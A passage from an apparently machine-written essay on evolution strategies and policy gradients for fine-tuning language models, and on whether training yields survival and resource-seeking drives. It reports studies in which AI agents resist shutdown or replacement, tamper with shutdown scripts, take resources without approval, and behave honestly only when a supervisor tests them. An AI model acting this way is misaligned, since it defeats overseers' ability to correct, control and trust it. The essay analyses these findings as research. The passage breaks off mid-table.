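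The score seems to curve strongly in only a few directions, so a walk this long doesn't ruin the model. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the number of these directions doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model. If so, ES needs enough copies to control the noise in those directions, however many weights the model has.

The equations of Dailey and colleagues make this more precise. The random part of each step lowers the expected reward by

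(α²/(2N)) · tr(Q)

where tr(Q) is the sum of the downward curvatures in all directions. Adding a billion weights that don't affect the score makes the random walk longer but leaves tr(Q) unchanged, so it costs nothing.

Liang and colleagues studied the curvature indirectly, by perturbing Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and checking how easily random changes improved the reward on three sets of questions. At every model size, small populations contained copies that scored higher than the original. Other work also suggests that few directions matter. *Neural Thickets* cites a 2026 result in which a language model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters.

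However, Dailey and colleagues found that ES doesn't need copies that improve on the original. Searching for such copies therefore gives only indirect evidence about why ES works, and the flatness of most directions is the more important part of the explanation.

Liang and colleagues also use this flatness to explain why reward can fall as training continues. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 school mathematics problems, the reward rose and then declined with both ES and GRPO.

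The explanation models the reward as a hill that is steep in some directions and gentle in others, with random noise in every step of the search. In a steep direction, the search soon reaches the top and then jitters around it. Noise carries it further from the top in a gentle direction, but the reward falls less per unit of distance. When steps are small, these two effects cancel, so the noise eventually lowers the reward by the same amount in every direction, though this takes longer in the gentle ones.

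Liang and colleagues simulated a hill with 16 steep directions (curvature 1) and 112 gentle ones (curvature 0.05). The gentle directions account for seven-eighths of the eventual loss from noise, but their loss builds up 20 times more slowly than that of the steep ones. The reward therefore rises while the steep directions improve and falls later as noise accumulates in the gentle ones. Larger populations reduced the decline.

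The population also has a lower limit when the reward is simply right or wrong, because many mirrored pairs then earn equal scores and provide no information. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* recommends a trial before training to estimate how often pairs tie. If 90% of pairs tied, for example, a program would need 29 pairs for a 95% chance that at least one had unequal scores. Below this limit, changing the learning rate or the optimiser doesn't help.

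### How much noise explains

Noisy gradient descent explains why ES moves the weights so far, why it changes nearly all of them, and why its updates are almost orthogonal to those of GRPO. It probably explains most of the forgetting too. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model along the ES update and along random directions, its performance on general tests declined similarly. Performance fell more when they moved it the same distance along the GRPO update, so GRPO preserved other abilities because it moved the weights less, not because its direction was safer.

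The most direct test would be to train with GRPO and add random noise to every weight after each step, but none of these teams ran it. To match the ES runs of Hoy and colleagues, the noise would need a standard deviation of α/√N, or about 0.00014. If this model forgot as much as the ES model, noise would be enough to explain the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on MNIST, where noisy SGD reproduced the ES learning curve.

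Some results suggest that ES sometimes does better than GRPO, which noise can't explain. Park and colleagues measured how well a model's claims to know an answer predicted whether it answered correctly, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.87 with GRPO and to 1.02 with ES. ES also raised the model's accuracy on the trivia questions from 35.7% to 51.2%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged at 35.0%. ES kept its advantage on a style of prompt that neither method had used in training. But the Countdown results are a reason for caution. There, too, a team that had developed an ES method reported a large lead over GRPO, and most of that lead disappeared when another team ran the comparison.

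If such advantages hold up, they could come from what each method optimises. GRPO raises the average reward of answers sampled from the model's probabilities. In these experiments, ES scored only the answer that each copy considered most probable, and averaged those scores over copies with different weights. The two methods would therefore optimise different functions even if both had perfect gradients. ES can improve by moving the right answer from second place to first, whereas GRPO also gains when a right answer already in first place becomes more probable.

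This difference might also affect how varied a model's answers are. In two papers from August 2026, Hayes and colleagues and Ba and colleagues reported that ES gives better coverage, which usually means that a model solves more problems when allowed several attempts. GRPO can reduce coverage if it concentrates probability on a few successful answers. A researcher could test whether the objective is responsible by scoring the ES copies on randomly sampled answers, as GRPO does, and checking whether the difference in coverage remains.

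## Which features of natural selection are said to produce drives

Language models trained with ES and with policy gradient methods differ in how much they forget and how far their weights move, but we can't infer from these differences whether a model will try to protect itself or gather resources. That depends partly on which feature of evolution, if any, produces such drives, and on whether ES shares it.

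### The argument that drives come from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that natural selection gave animals their goals. They define intelligence as the ability to learn and to use what is learned to reach a goal, so intelligence does not itself supply the goal. It evolved because it helped organisms survive and reproduce, aims that even the simplest organisms have as instincts. Because AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", Zador and LeCun argue, these systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them.

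The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made a similar case. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he traced the behaviour of power-hungry despots to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he added that natural selection is inherently competitive, which is why human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. A system "designed rather than evolved" could instead think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. *The Selfish Machine* notes that, on this view, evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy might threaten us, but intelligence we created would not.

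Comparisons between animals are better evidence about the drive for dominance than about the drive to survive. Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies and that female orangutans don't seek dominance, while males of both species fight over mates. They conclude that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. But all these animals evolved and all of them try to stay alive, so comparing them can't show whether an intelligence with a different origin would also try to stay alive.

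Pinker's contrast between designed and evolved systems also leaves out neural networks, which are neither designed nor evolved in the usual sense. Developers design a network's layout and the score used to train it, but training finds the weights. Even if AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, they could acquire one in another way.

### Two routes to a drive

One possible source of drives is selection for persistence. When things vary and copy themselves, the variants that avoid destruction and make more copies remain, even if they don't want anything. For example, bacteria that resist an antibiotic replace those that don't.

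The other source is instrumental convergence. Survival and resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have a reason to seek them. This requires an agent that pursues a goal, but not a population, copying or an evolutionary past. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says that most commentators on catastrophic AI risk rely on instrumental convergence and pay surprisingly little attention to natural selection.

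An agent that values survival only as a means to another goal will give up survival when it no longer serves that goal. The *Q\*bert* agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained kept jumping to its death because doing so earned enough points to replace the lost life.

The training methods differ much more in selection for persistence than in instrumental convergence.

| Method | Selection for persistence | Instrumental convergence |
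|---|---|---|
| SGD on a fixed set of examples | No: there is one network, without rivals | Little scope: the network's output doesn't affect which example comes next |
| Policy gradients | No: there is one network, without rivals | Possible if survival or resources raise the score |
| ES | No: the program discards every copy after its test | Possible if survival or resources raise the score |
| Genetic algorithm | Partly: networks last and multiply, but through their scores | Possible if survival or resources raise the score |
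| Self-replicating programs, as in Tierra and Avida | Yes: the programs that last and copy themselves are the ones that remain | Not needed: extra processor time leads directly to more copies |

### Selection for persistence, inside and outside training

In ES, a copy cannot influence later copies just by outlasting the others. Suppose a copy could act on the computer that runs the training, as a coding agent might, and used this ability to avoid deletion. Its file would remain, but the program would still compute the next θ from the scores. Later copies would inherit the tendency to avoid deletion only if it had also raised the score.

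A genetic algorithm (GA) could more easily select for self-preservation than an evolution strategy could. If a network could keep itself on the list of parents, the program would go on copying it, and its descendants would inherit that ability even if it didn't improve their performance on the task. The networks that Such and colleagues evolved couldn't do this, because they could only move a joystick, so they stayed on the list only by scoring well.

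An ES copy that escaped from the training computer and reproduced elsewhere would also start a lineage. Selection could then favour the descendants best at evading removal, but the ES algorithm would no longer be involved.

Selection can also act on finished AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Lewontin's three conditions to them, but replaces heredity with "retention", which means only that later versions resemble earlier ones. A company meets this condition when it customises an existing model, imitates a rival's or reuses an effective set of training data. A system's fitness is how widely it spreads. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Chrome attracted users with new features, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

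Hendrycks doesn't assume that AI systems will want to survive, any more than browsers did. In his hypothetical scenario, companies give their agents different limits. An agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it tends to do better and other companies copy it. An agent that persuades its overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability stays in use longer. Over many generations such traits become common, even if no developer intended them.

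Human Progress replies that AI systems are still domesticated. Humans decide which models to develop and release, and designers, consumers and regulators mostly favour friendly, cooperative ones. Godfrey-Smith's example of the cattle breeder shows that this control changes which traits spread but doesn't stop selection. The reply is therefore most convincing for traits that buyers can observe. Hendrycks notes that a product can also win users by merely appearing useful, and a customer can't easily check how an agent would react to being switched off.

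This kind of selection gives no reason to worry about ES in particular. Customers judge a model by its behaviour and price, so the argument applies equally to models trained with GRPO.

### Survival and resources as means to other goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument for instrumental convergence. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) uses "drives" for tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". His 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so by its own values it should resist. It should also try to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help it play more or better chess, and it has no built-in reason to care who gets hurt. Omohundro says the same pressures apply whether developers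 build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects that this thesis relies too much on an analogy with evolved organisms, but the chess robot's reasons for staying on don't depend on where its goal came from. The article's stronger objection is that properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. A robot whose goal is to play chess until someone tells it to stop has no reason to resist. Ordinary chess programs are simpler still, since they choose a move for the current position without considering whether anyone will switch off the computer.

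Later work turned the argument into a counting problem. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example based on the game *Pac-Man*. Going left leads to a ghost and death, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is the best in the other four. More generally, with one shutdown outcome and n others, shutdown is best in one of every n + 1 orders.

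*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version, partly in response to Zador, LeCun and others, who hold that such fears come from treating machines as if they were human. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, each with a reward, and requires some conditions on how the states connect. If, after relabelling the states, one action keeps open every possibility that another does, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as the second.

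"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward. A state that lets the agent choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

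### From a theorem to a trained network

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers only optimal behaviour, and trained networks are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, whenever an agent's settings lead it to choose death, swapping some of the settings must make it choose survival instead. Even an agent that picks one of the three *Pac-Man* outcomes at random, and therefore survives two times out of three, meets this condition, so a tendency to seek power in this sense doesn't have to involve a drive.

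In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises predicting behaviour by counting goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but nothing about his upbringing makes that swap likely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of possible bad value systems without making him any more likely to have one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

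Thorstad also reverses the count by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains 99 linked states and the agent can stay in any of them, the power of entering it is 0.99. The theorem would then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. One could answer that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep as much the same, but then we can no longer predict much about what agents will do from the number of states. A defender of the theorem can still say that many real-world outcomes differ in ways that matter to almost any goal.

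What a network learns to pursue can also differ from its reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the analysis to learned goals and argued that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also reports a caution from Turner, the lead author of the original theorem, that trained policies do not optimise reward. It leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

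The formal case for a drive to acquire resources is weaker still, because Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad separates the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he has other values. He mainly disputes the much stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A system could have a modest drive for survival or resources without pursuing power to that extent.

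Training can turn a useful means into something an agent pursues for its own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent could come to pursue survival in the same way if staying active raised its score in nearly every training task. Thorstad thinks that such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. But if survival raised the score in all of those environments, their variety would not teach a network to treat it as only a means.

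This could happen with ES, policy gradients or a GA, because the user supplies the task and the score. The method must also be good enough to learn the task. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their theory with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must avoid deadly traps to collect treasure. Salimans and colleagues reported scores of 0 for ES and 53 for A3C on this game, so moving the treasure would probably have changed little about what either network learned. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and therefore show stronger tendencies.

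Language models may also acquire drives when they first learn to predict text, much of it written by people who fear death and want power. A model that imitates such text can reproduce these motives even if nothing in its training rewarded survival. The drives would then come from human evolution through the model's data, whether the developer later used ES or GRPO.

### Credit over long tasks

Many networks can earn the same score, and the search method affects which of them training finds. The benefits of protecting oneself and gathering resources often come late, so ES could make drives more likely if it were better at learning behaviour with delayed benefits.

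Suppose an agent can give up 1 point at the start of a game to build something that earns 10 points 500 steps later. Many policy gradient methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps after an action by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, the 10 points count as only 0.07, so training discourages building it. ES uses the total score, which is 9 points higher if the agent builds it, so ES favours networks that do.

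Discounting also weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent must choose between a shutdown state and the first of nine other states, and can stay in any of the nine. If only the next reward counts, shutdown is the better choice for half of all ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is best only when it has the highest reward of the ten states, which happens in one tenth of the shuffles.

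Developers discount future rewards mainly to reduce noise, which in a policy gradient method builds up with every random move in the episode. Discounting and training the program to predict future rewards both reduce the effective number of steps, but Salimans and colleagues warn that either can bias the estimate when actions have lasting effects. Noise doesn't build up this way in ES, so ES doesn't need either technique.

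They tested this on *Pong* by letting the network choose a move on every frame, or only on every second, third or fourth frame. ES learned about equally fast in all four versions and finished in around 100 updates. The test covers only one simple game and a fourfold range in the number of decisions, so it gives little indication of how ES would do on a task with thousands of important decisions.

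The argument about noise also rests on the assumptions that single actions have little correlation with the final score and that both methods explore to a similar extent. ES has its own noise, which grows with the number of weights instead of the number of steps. GRPO, as usually applied to language models, rewards every word of an answer for the final result without discounting. For these models, any advantage of ES on long tasks would have to come from lower noise.

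None of these methods rewards anything that happens after the episode ends. Surviving past its test does not raise an ES copy's score, so long episodes reward survival only within the task. To resist deletion or retraining, a network would have to generalize what it learned in the task to a situation that was never scored.

### Robust habits and unrewarded traits

ES tends to find robust weights, which could affect how broad a habit becomes but gives no general reason to expect drives. "Always gather resources" may be simpler than "gather resources when this task requires them", and may survive noise in the weights better. If so, training with a large σ would favour the broader habit, which is closer to a drive. But "always stop when told to" might be just as simple and robust. The effect of smoothing would therefore depend on how the network implements each habit.

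Random drift in unrewarded traits is unlikely to build a complicated behaviour, but it could damage an existing one. Suppose a developer trains a model to accept interruption and then uses ES to improve its arithmetic. If the score doesn't measure how the model responds to interruption, drift could weaken the model's acceptance of it. The model might then act on a drive it already had. The developer could reduce this risk by testing interruptions during fine-tuning and including the results in the score.

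### The dispute over the evolution analogy

People also use evolution as evidence about AI without claiming that training is natural selection. At Davos in January 2026, Yuval Noah Harari cited four billion years of evolution to argue that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that this may be a skewed view of evolution.

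*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares evolution and gradient descent more carefully, treating both as outer searches that can produce a system that does its own searching. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive success. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules that evolution has built in, but humans also plan towards goals of their own. Those goals can conflict with reproductive success, as when people use contraception. Gradient descent might likewise produce a network that plans towards a goal other than its score.

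This argument doesn't depend on lineages or a struggle for existence. Hubinger and colleagues group genetic algorithms with gradient descent as forms of local search, which improve a system through small changes. Whether a network learns to plan depends largely on the task and what the network can represent. A network that does learn to plan becomes the kind of goal-seeking system Omohundro had in mind.

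Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He points out that human evolution has two levels, a slow search over genomes and the learning within each brain. In his view, the genome corresponds to the code of a learning algorithm, and a network's trained weights correspond to what a person learns during life. Since human programmers write the learning code, he thinks an outer search like evolution is unlikely to do most of the designing.

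Quintin Pope develops a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour does not. Pope argues that humans advanced suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. Each person starts again from a genome, and before culture could pass knowledge on, most of what people learned died with them. SGD directly updates the weights that hold what a network has learned, so it doesn't lose knowledge in this way.

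Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained modern humans in one environment and released them into another, as developers might do with a network. People alive today learned in the modern world, not on the savannah, through reward circuits in the brain. They like ice cream because eating it activates those circuits, and Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions.

On both accounts, ES belongs with SGD, because it also directly updates the weights that hold the network's knowledge. Its role would be closer to evolution's if a developer used it to find a network that goes on learning during each episode. Salimans and colleagues proposed this "learning-to-learn" as future work. But the earlier demonstration they cite used a policy gradient method, so this two-level arrangement isn't specific to ES either.

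Defenders of the analogy can reply that they need evolution only to show that the problem is possible. Evolution selected strongly for one thing and produced minds that want other things. Differences in mechanism affect how likely this is to happen again, but they don't make it impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied to Pope in 2023. Pope accepts that progress could accelerate sharply if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data, and Mowshowitz considers these possibilities close to the original concern. Byrnes remains worried about systems that learn the way brains do, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to give them safe goals.

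The dispute is mainly about whether a network's goals will match what its developers rewarded, but instrumental convergence doesn't require a mismatch. Omohundro's robot has exactly the goal its makers gave it, to play chess, and that goal gives it a reason to stay switched on.

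## What experiments show about survival and resource seeking under each kind of training

### Programs that copy themselves

Tierra shows what selection for persistence can produce by itself, because its programs have no task and nobody scores them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra gave each program a slice of processor time in turn. Once the memory was about 80% full, it began deleting programs, mainly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Programs mutated through random changes to the memory and errors in copying.

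Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. The simplest has 45 instructions and can arise from one mutation. A program in Tierra measures its own length by searching for a marker at its end, and the mutation turns an earlier marker into an end marker. The mutant therefore copies only its first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine. Its offspring can still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's code but lets them run it. Since the offspring have less to copy, they outcompete the neighbour.

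Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted this parasite, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, took processor time from the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite from then on. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Later programs could reproduce only in groups of close relatives, and cheaters invaded those groups.

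Competition for memory and processor time thus produced programs that took resources from others, although none of them had a goal or could plan. Ray's rules also affected what evolved. Equal slices of processor time favoured small programs, and he could favour large ones by giving them more time per instruction. If a drive is a tendency that holds across many situations, a parasite has at most a very narrow one, since it does little except run a neighbour's code.

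*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes organisms in Avida that evolved to defeat a test. Charles Ofria was studying how organisms cope with frequent mutations and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise.

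Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. He randomised the inputs, but the organisms then evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestor.

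The test result determined which organisms were deleted, so selection favored mutations that hid an organism's speed over those that revealed it. The organisms did not need to understand the test.

Selection for persistence can also affect an algorithm with an outside score. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs with a GA, researchers found that programs kept growing and filling up with code that did nothing. This code didn't improve any program's score. It spread because most random changes to working code are harmful, while changes to useless code have no effect, so programs with a lot of useless code were more likely to have offspring that worked as well as they did. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe this as evolution having an "agenda" of its own.

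Self-replication can start without a designer like Ray. In *Computational Life* (2024), researchers at Google and the University of Chicago let random programs in several simple programming languages interact and modify themselves. Self-replicating programs tended to arise, with or without random mutations, even though nothing scored the programs. John Koza had earlier found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

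### Agents that never replicate

Agents can learn to control resources without replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek and earned points only for staying hidden or finding the hiders. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. These agents had not learned from human text, so they can't have picked up the behaviour by imitating people. The result fits instrumental convergence, but it comes from a single game in which controlling the blocks was a good way to win.

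Results from language models are harder to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weakly positive. In one, a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the model may just have been solving the immediate problem. In another experiment, models working on math problems sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. A follow-up analysis attributed much of this sabotage to ambiguous instructions.

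In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a test to reduce both problems. They gave agents seven tasks in a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that most versions of the task prohibited. In one task, cloud services were about to slow down because the budget had run short, and the agent could take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent had to submit its analyses before its machine shut down, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls.

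They ran ten models three times on eight versions of every task, a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. The versions differed in one condition at a time, which gives some evidence about causes:

- Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs.
- When the shortcut was allowed, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points.
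- Adding a threat to the agent's existence to a version with critical stakes changed the number from 4 to 3 in 210 runs. With so few cases, the test could have missed a doubling.

So the agents mostly took resources or resisted shutdown when they couldn't finish the task otherwise. Instrumental convergence predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that models give too much weight to the instruction to finish. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report that the task was blocked reduced this to 4 of 18. A strong drive for survival or resources would probably be harder to remove.

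In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) tested agents in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person left it to the agent to carry out a step such as shutting itself down, handing its work to a replacement or giving up computing power. The team counted it as self-preservation when the agent protested, stalled or blocked the step. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, the rate was 26.4%, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the cases counted as self-preservation, the step never happened.

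Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of conversations. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. These rates are not comparable with the 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices*, because SurvAIval also counts mild protests. Its basic scenarios also combine eight pressures, including severe consequences for the agent and little oversight.

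The most informative part of the study is a set of matched pairs, in which the agent faces the same decision but someone or something else bears the loss.

| Decision | First version | Self-preservation or sabotage | Second version | Self-preservation or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent | 21% | It will monitor another agent or a human employee | 7% |
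| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | 24% | The score has no such consequence | 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds nothing that others need | 10% | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | 54% |
| Make a cost cut | It removes the agent | 51% | It removes an ordinary tool | 64% |

The first two pairs are evidence that some agents resist a change because it affects them. Vague instructions are a poor explanation, since they should have caused similar errors in both versions. The last two pairs show how easily other concerns can be mistaken for self-preservation in a test. Agents protected a clinic's notes far more often than their own memory, and they resisted losing an ordinary tool at least as often as losing themselves.

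The headline rate also depends partly on how the researchers classified behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers counted this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, though they acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable.

The severity of the threat to the agent mattered more in this study than in *Instrumental Choices*. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of conversations in which it resisted and the step never happened fell from 24% to 12%. Cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all conversations, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the pattern suggests that the two kinds of resistance have different causes.

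### What reinforcement learning adds

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison between models that share a base but differ in later training. The researchers showed each model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether to replace the old system with the slightly better new one, once with the model playing the old system and once with it playing the new one. They measured how often a model chose to keep the old system when playing it, but to replace it when playing the new one.

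Over 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. A model answering at random would do it 25% of the time but would make the opposite reversal just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that reversal extremely rare.

Qwen3-30B-Instruct had a rate of 76.6%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which comes from the same base model but was trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, had a rate of 33.2%. If training on reward generally strengthened self-preservation, we would expect the Thinking model to have the higher rate. However, its lower rate may come from reasoning before answering, regardless of how the model learned to reason. With the same weights, Qwen3-8B had a rate of 41.6% when its reasoning was switched on and 85.6% when it was switched off.

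Role-play is a serious alternative explanation for these reversals, because the prompts told the model which system it was, and a model that argues for whichever side it represents would also reverse its answer. To test this, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge the same scores as outsiders. These verdicts agreed with the ones the models gave as the new system, but the most biased models gave different verdicts as the old system. So most of the bias came from resisting replacement, whereas a model that argued equally for both sides would have been biased in both roles. The models could still have learned from human writing that people in established positions resist replacement.

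None of these three studies can rule out imitation, because all the models they tested had learned from human text. The models also came from developers who used different data and training methods, so the large differences between them don't show how a training method affects self-preservation.

### The same task under different methods

A brief search found no study that trains the same agent on the same task with ES, a GA and a policy gradient method to compare their effects on survival or resource seeking. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) comes closest. It uses a small grid world based on one in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent has to walk to a goal, and a supervisor may stop it on the way. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the off switch.

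One experiment compared agents trained with an evolution strategy (a version of CMA-ES that handles noisy scores) with agents trained by three methods that estimate the value of each action. The agents trained with the evolution strategy or Empirical Sarsa learned to disable their off switch, while those trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa generally left it alone.

The difference comes from what each method optimises. The evolution strategy uses the total reward an agent actually receives, which an interruption lowers. Q-learning estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the agent will be free to take the best action next. Its estimates therefore ignore interruptions, and by those estimates the detour to the button only wastes time. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including any interruption, whereas Virtual Sarsa uses the action the agent would have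 chosen.

Langlois and Everitt note that genetic algorithms have the same objective as evolution strategies. A policy gradient method that follows the gradient of total reward should also give agents the same incentive to disable the switch. The main experiments included neither method. Using an evolution strategy instead of Q-learning therefore made shutdown avoidance more likely in this task because of the objective, not because of anything to do with descent or reproduction.

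Another of their experiments produced behaviour much like that of Ofria's organisms. An agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and could gain one extra point in either by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The real task was worth more points. If the agent chose it, a supervisor first checked what the agent would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy found the highest-scoring policy, which was to choose the real task and exploit the flaw in reality but not in the simulation. Q-learning's agents tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught them.

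A deceptive response to testing can arise with or without reproduction. In Avida, organisms that behaved differently under test left more descendants. CMA-ES samples don't have descendants, but in this experiment the same behavior earned them more points.

In *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Milano and Nolfi (2022) compared OpenAI's ES with PPO on standard control problems and found that the two methods produced different behaviour and that the choice of reward function affected them differently. A fair comparison of survival and resource seeking would therefore need several reward functions, because a single one might suit only one method.

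### An experiment with two factors

A researcher could separate the explanations by varying the search method and the rule for copying networks independently. The environment could combine the off switch from *AI Safety Gridworlds* with the energy rule in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where agents use energy at every step and die when they run out. The agents would be small networks with random initial weights, so any survival behavior they showed couldn't have come from human text.

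Suppose an agent earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, and a light shows whether a supervisor will switch the agent off before or after the delivery. The agent can disable the off switch, but this takes time and lowers its score by 2 points.

| Time of shutdown | Score if the agent disables the switch | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | 8 | 0 |
| After delivery | 8 | 10 |

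An agent that treats survival only as a means to a higher score should disable the switch in the first case and leave it alone in the second. Energy would work the same way. The agent needs some energy to make the delivery, but collecting more takes extra time and only keeps the agent active after the delivery.

The first factor is the search method, which would be ES, a GA or a policy gradient method. All three would start from the same networks and use delivery points as their only score. The second factor is how networks are chosen for copying. Each method would train 20 networks side by side, and at regular intervals the program would replace some of them with copies of others. With the GA, each of the 20 would be a small population, represented by its best network. In one condition, the program would copy only networks whose agents were still active long after the delivery. In the other,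 it would copy the same number of networks, chosen at random.

The researcher would repeat each of these six groups with perhaps 30 separate sets of networks and treat each set as one result, because networks in the same set come to share ancestors. The researcher would then compare agents with equal delivery scores, measuring how often they disabled the switch when shutdown came after delivery and how much more energy they collected than they needed. The researcher would also test the agents on a new map, with a different kind of off switch and no points to earn, to see whether the tendency was broad enough to count as a drive.

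The views differ mainly in what they predict about protection that earns no points.

| View | Random copying | Copying that depends on survival |
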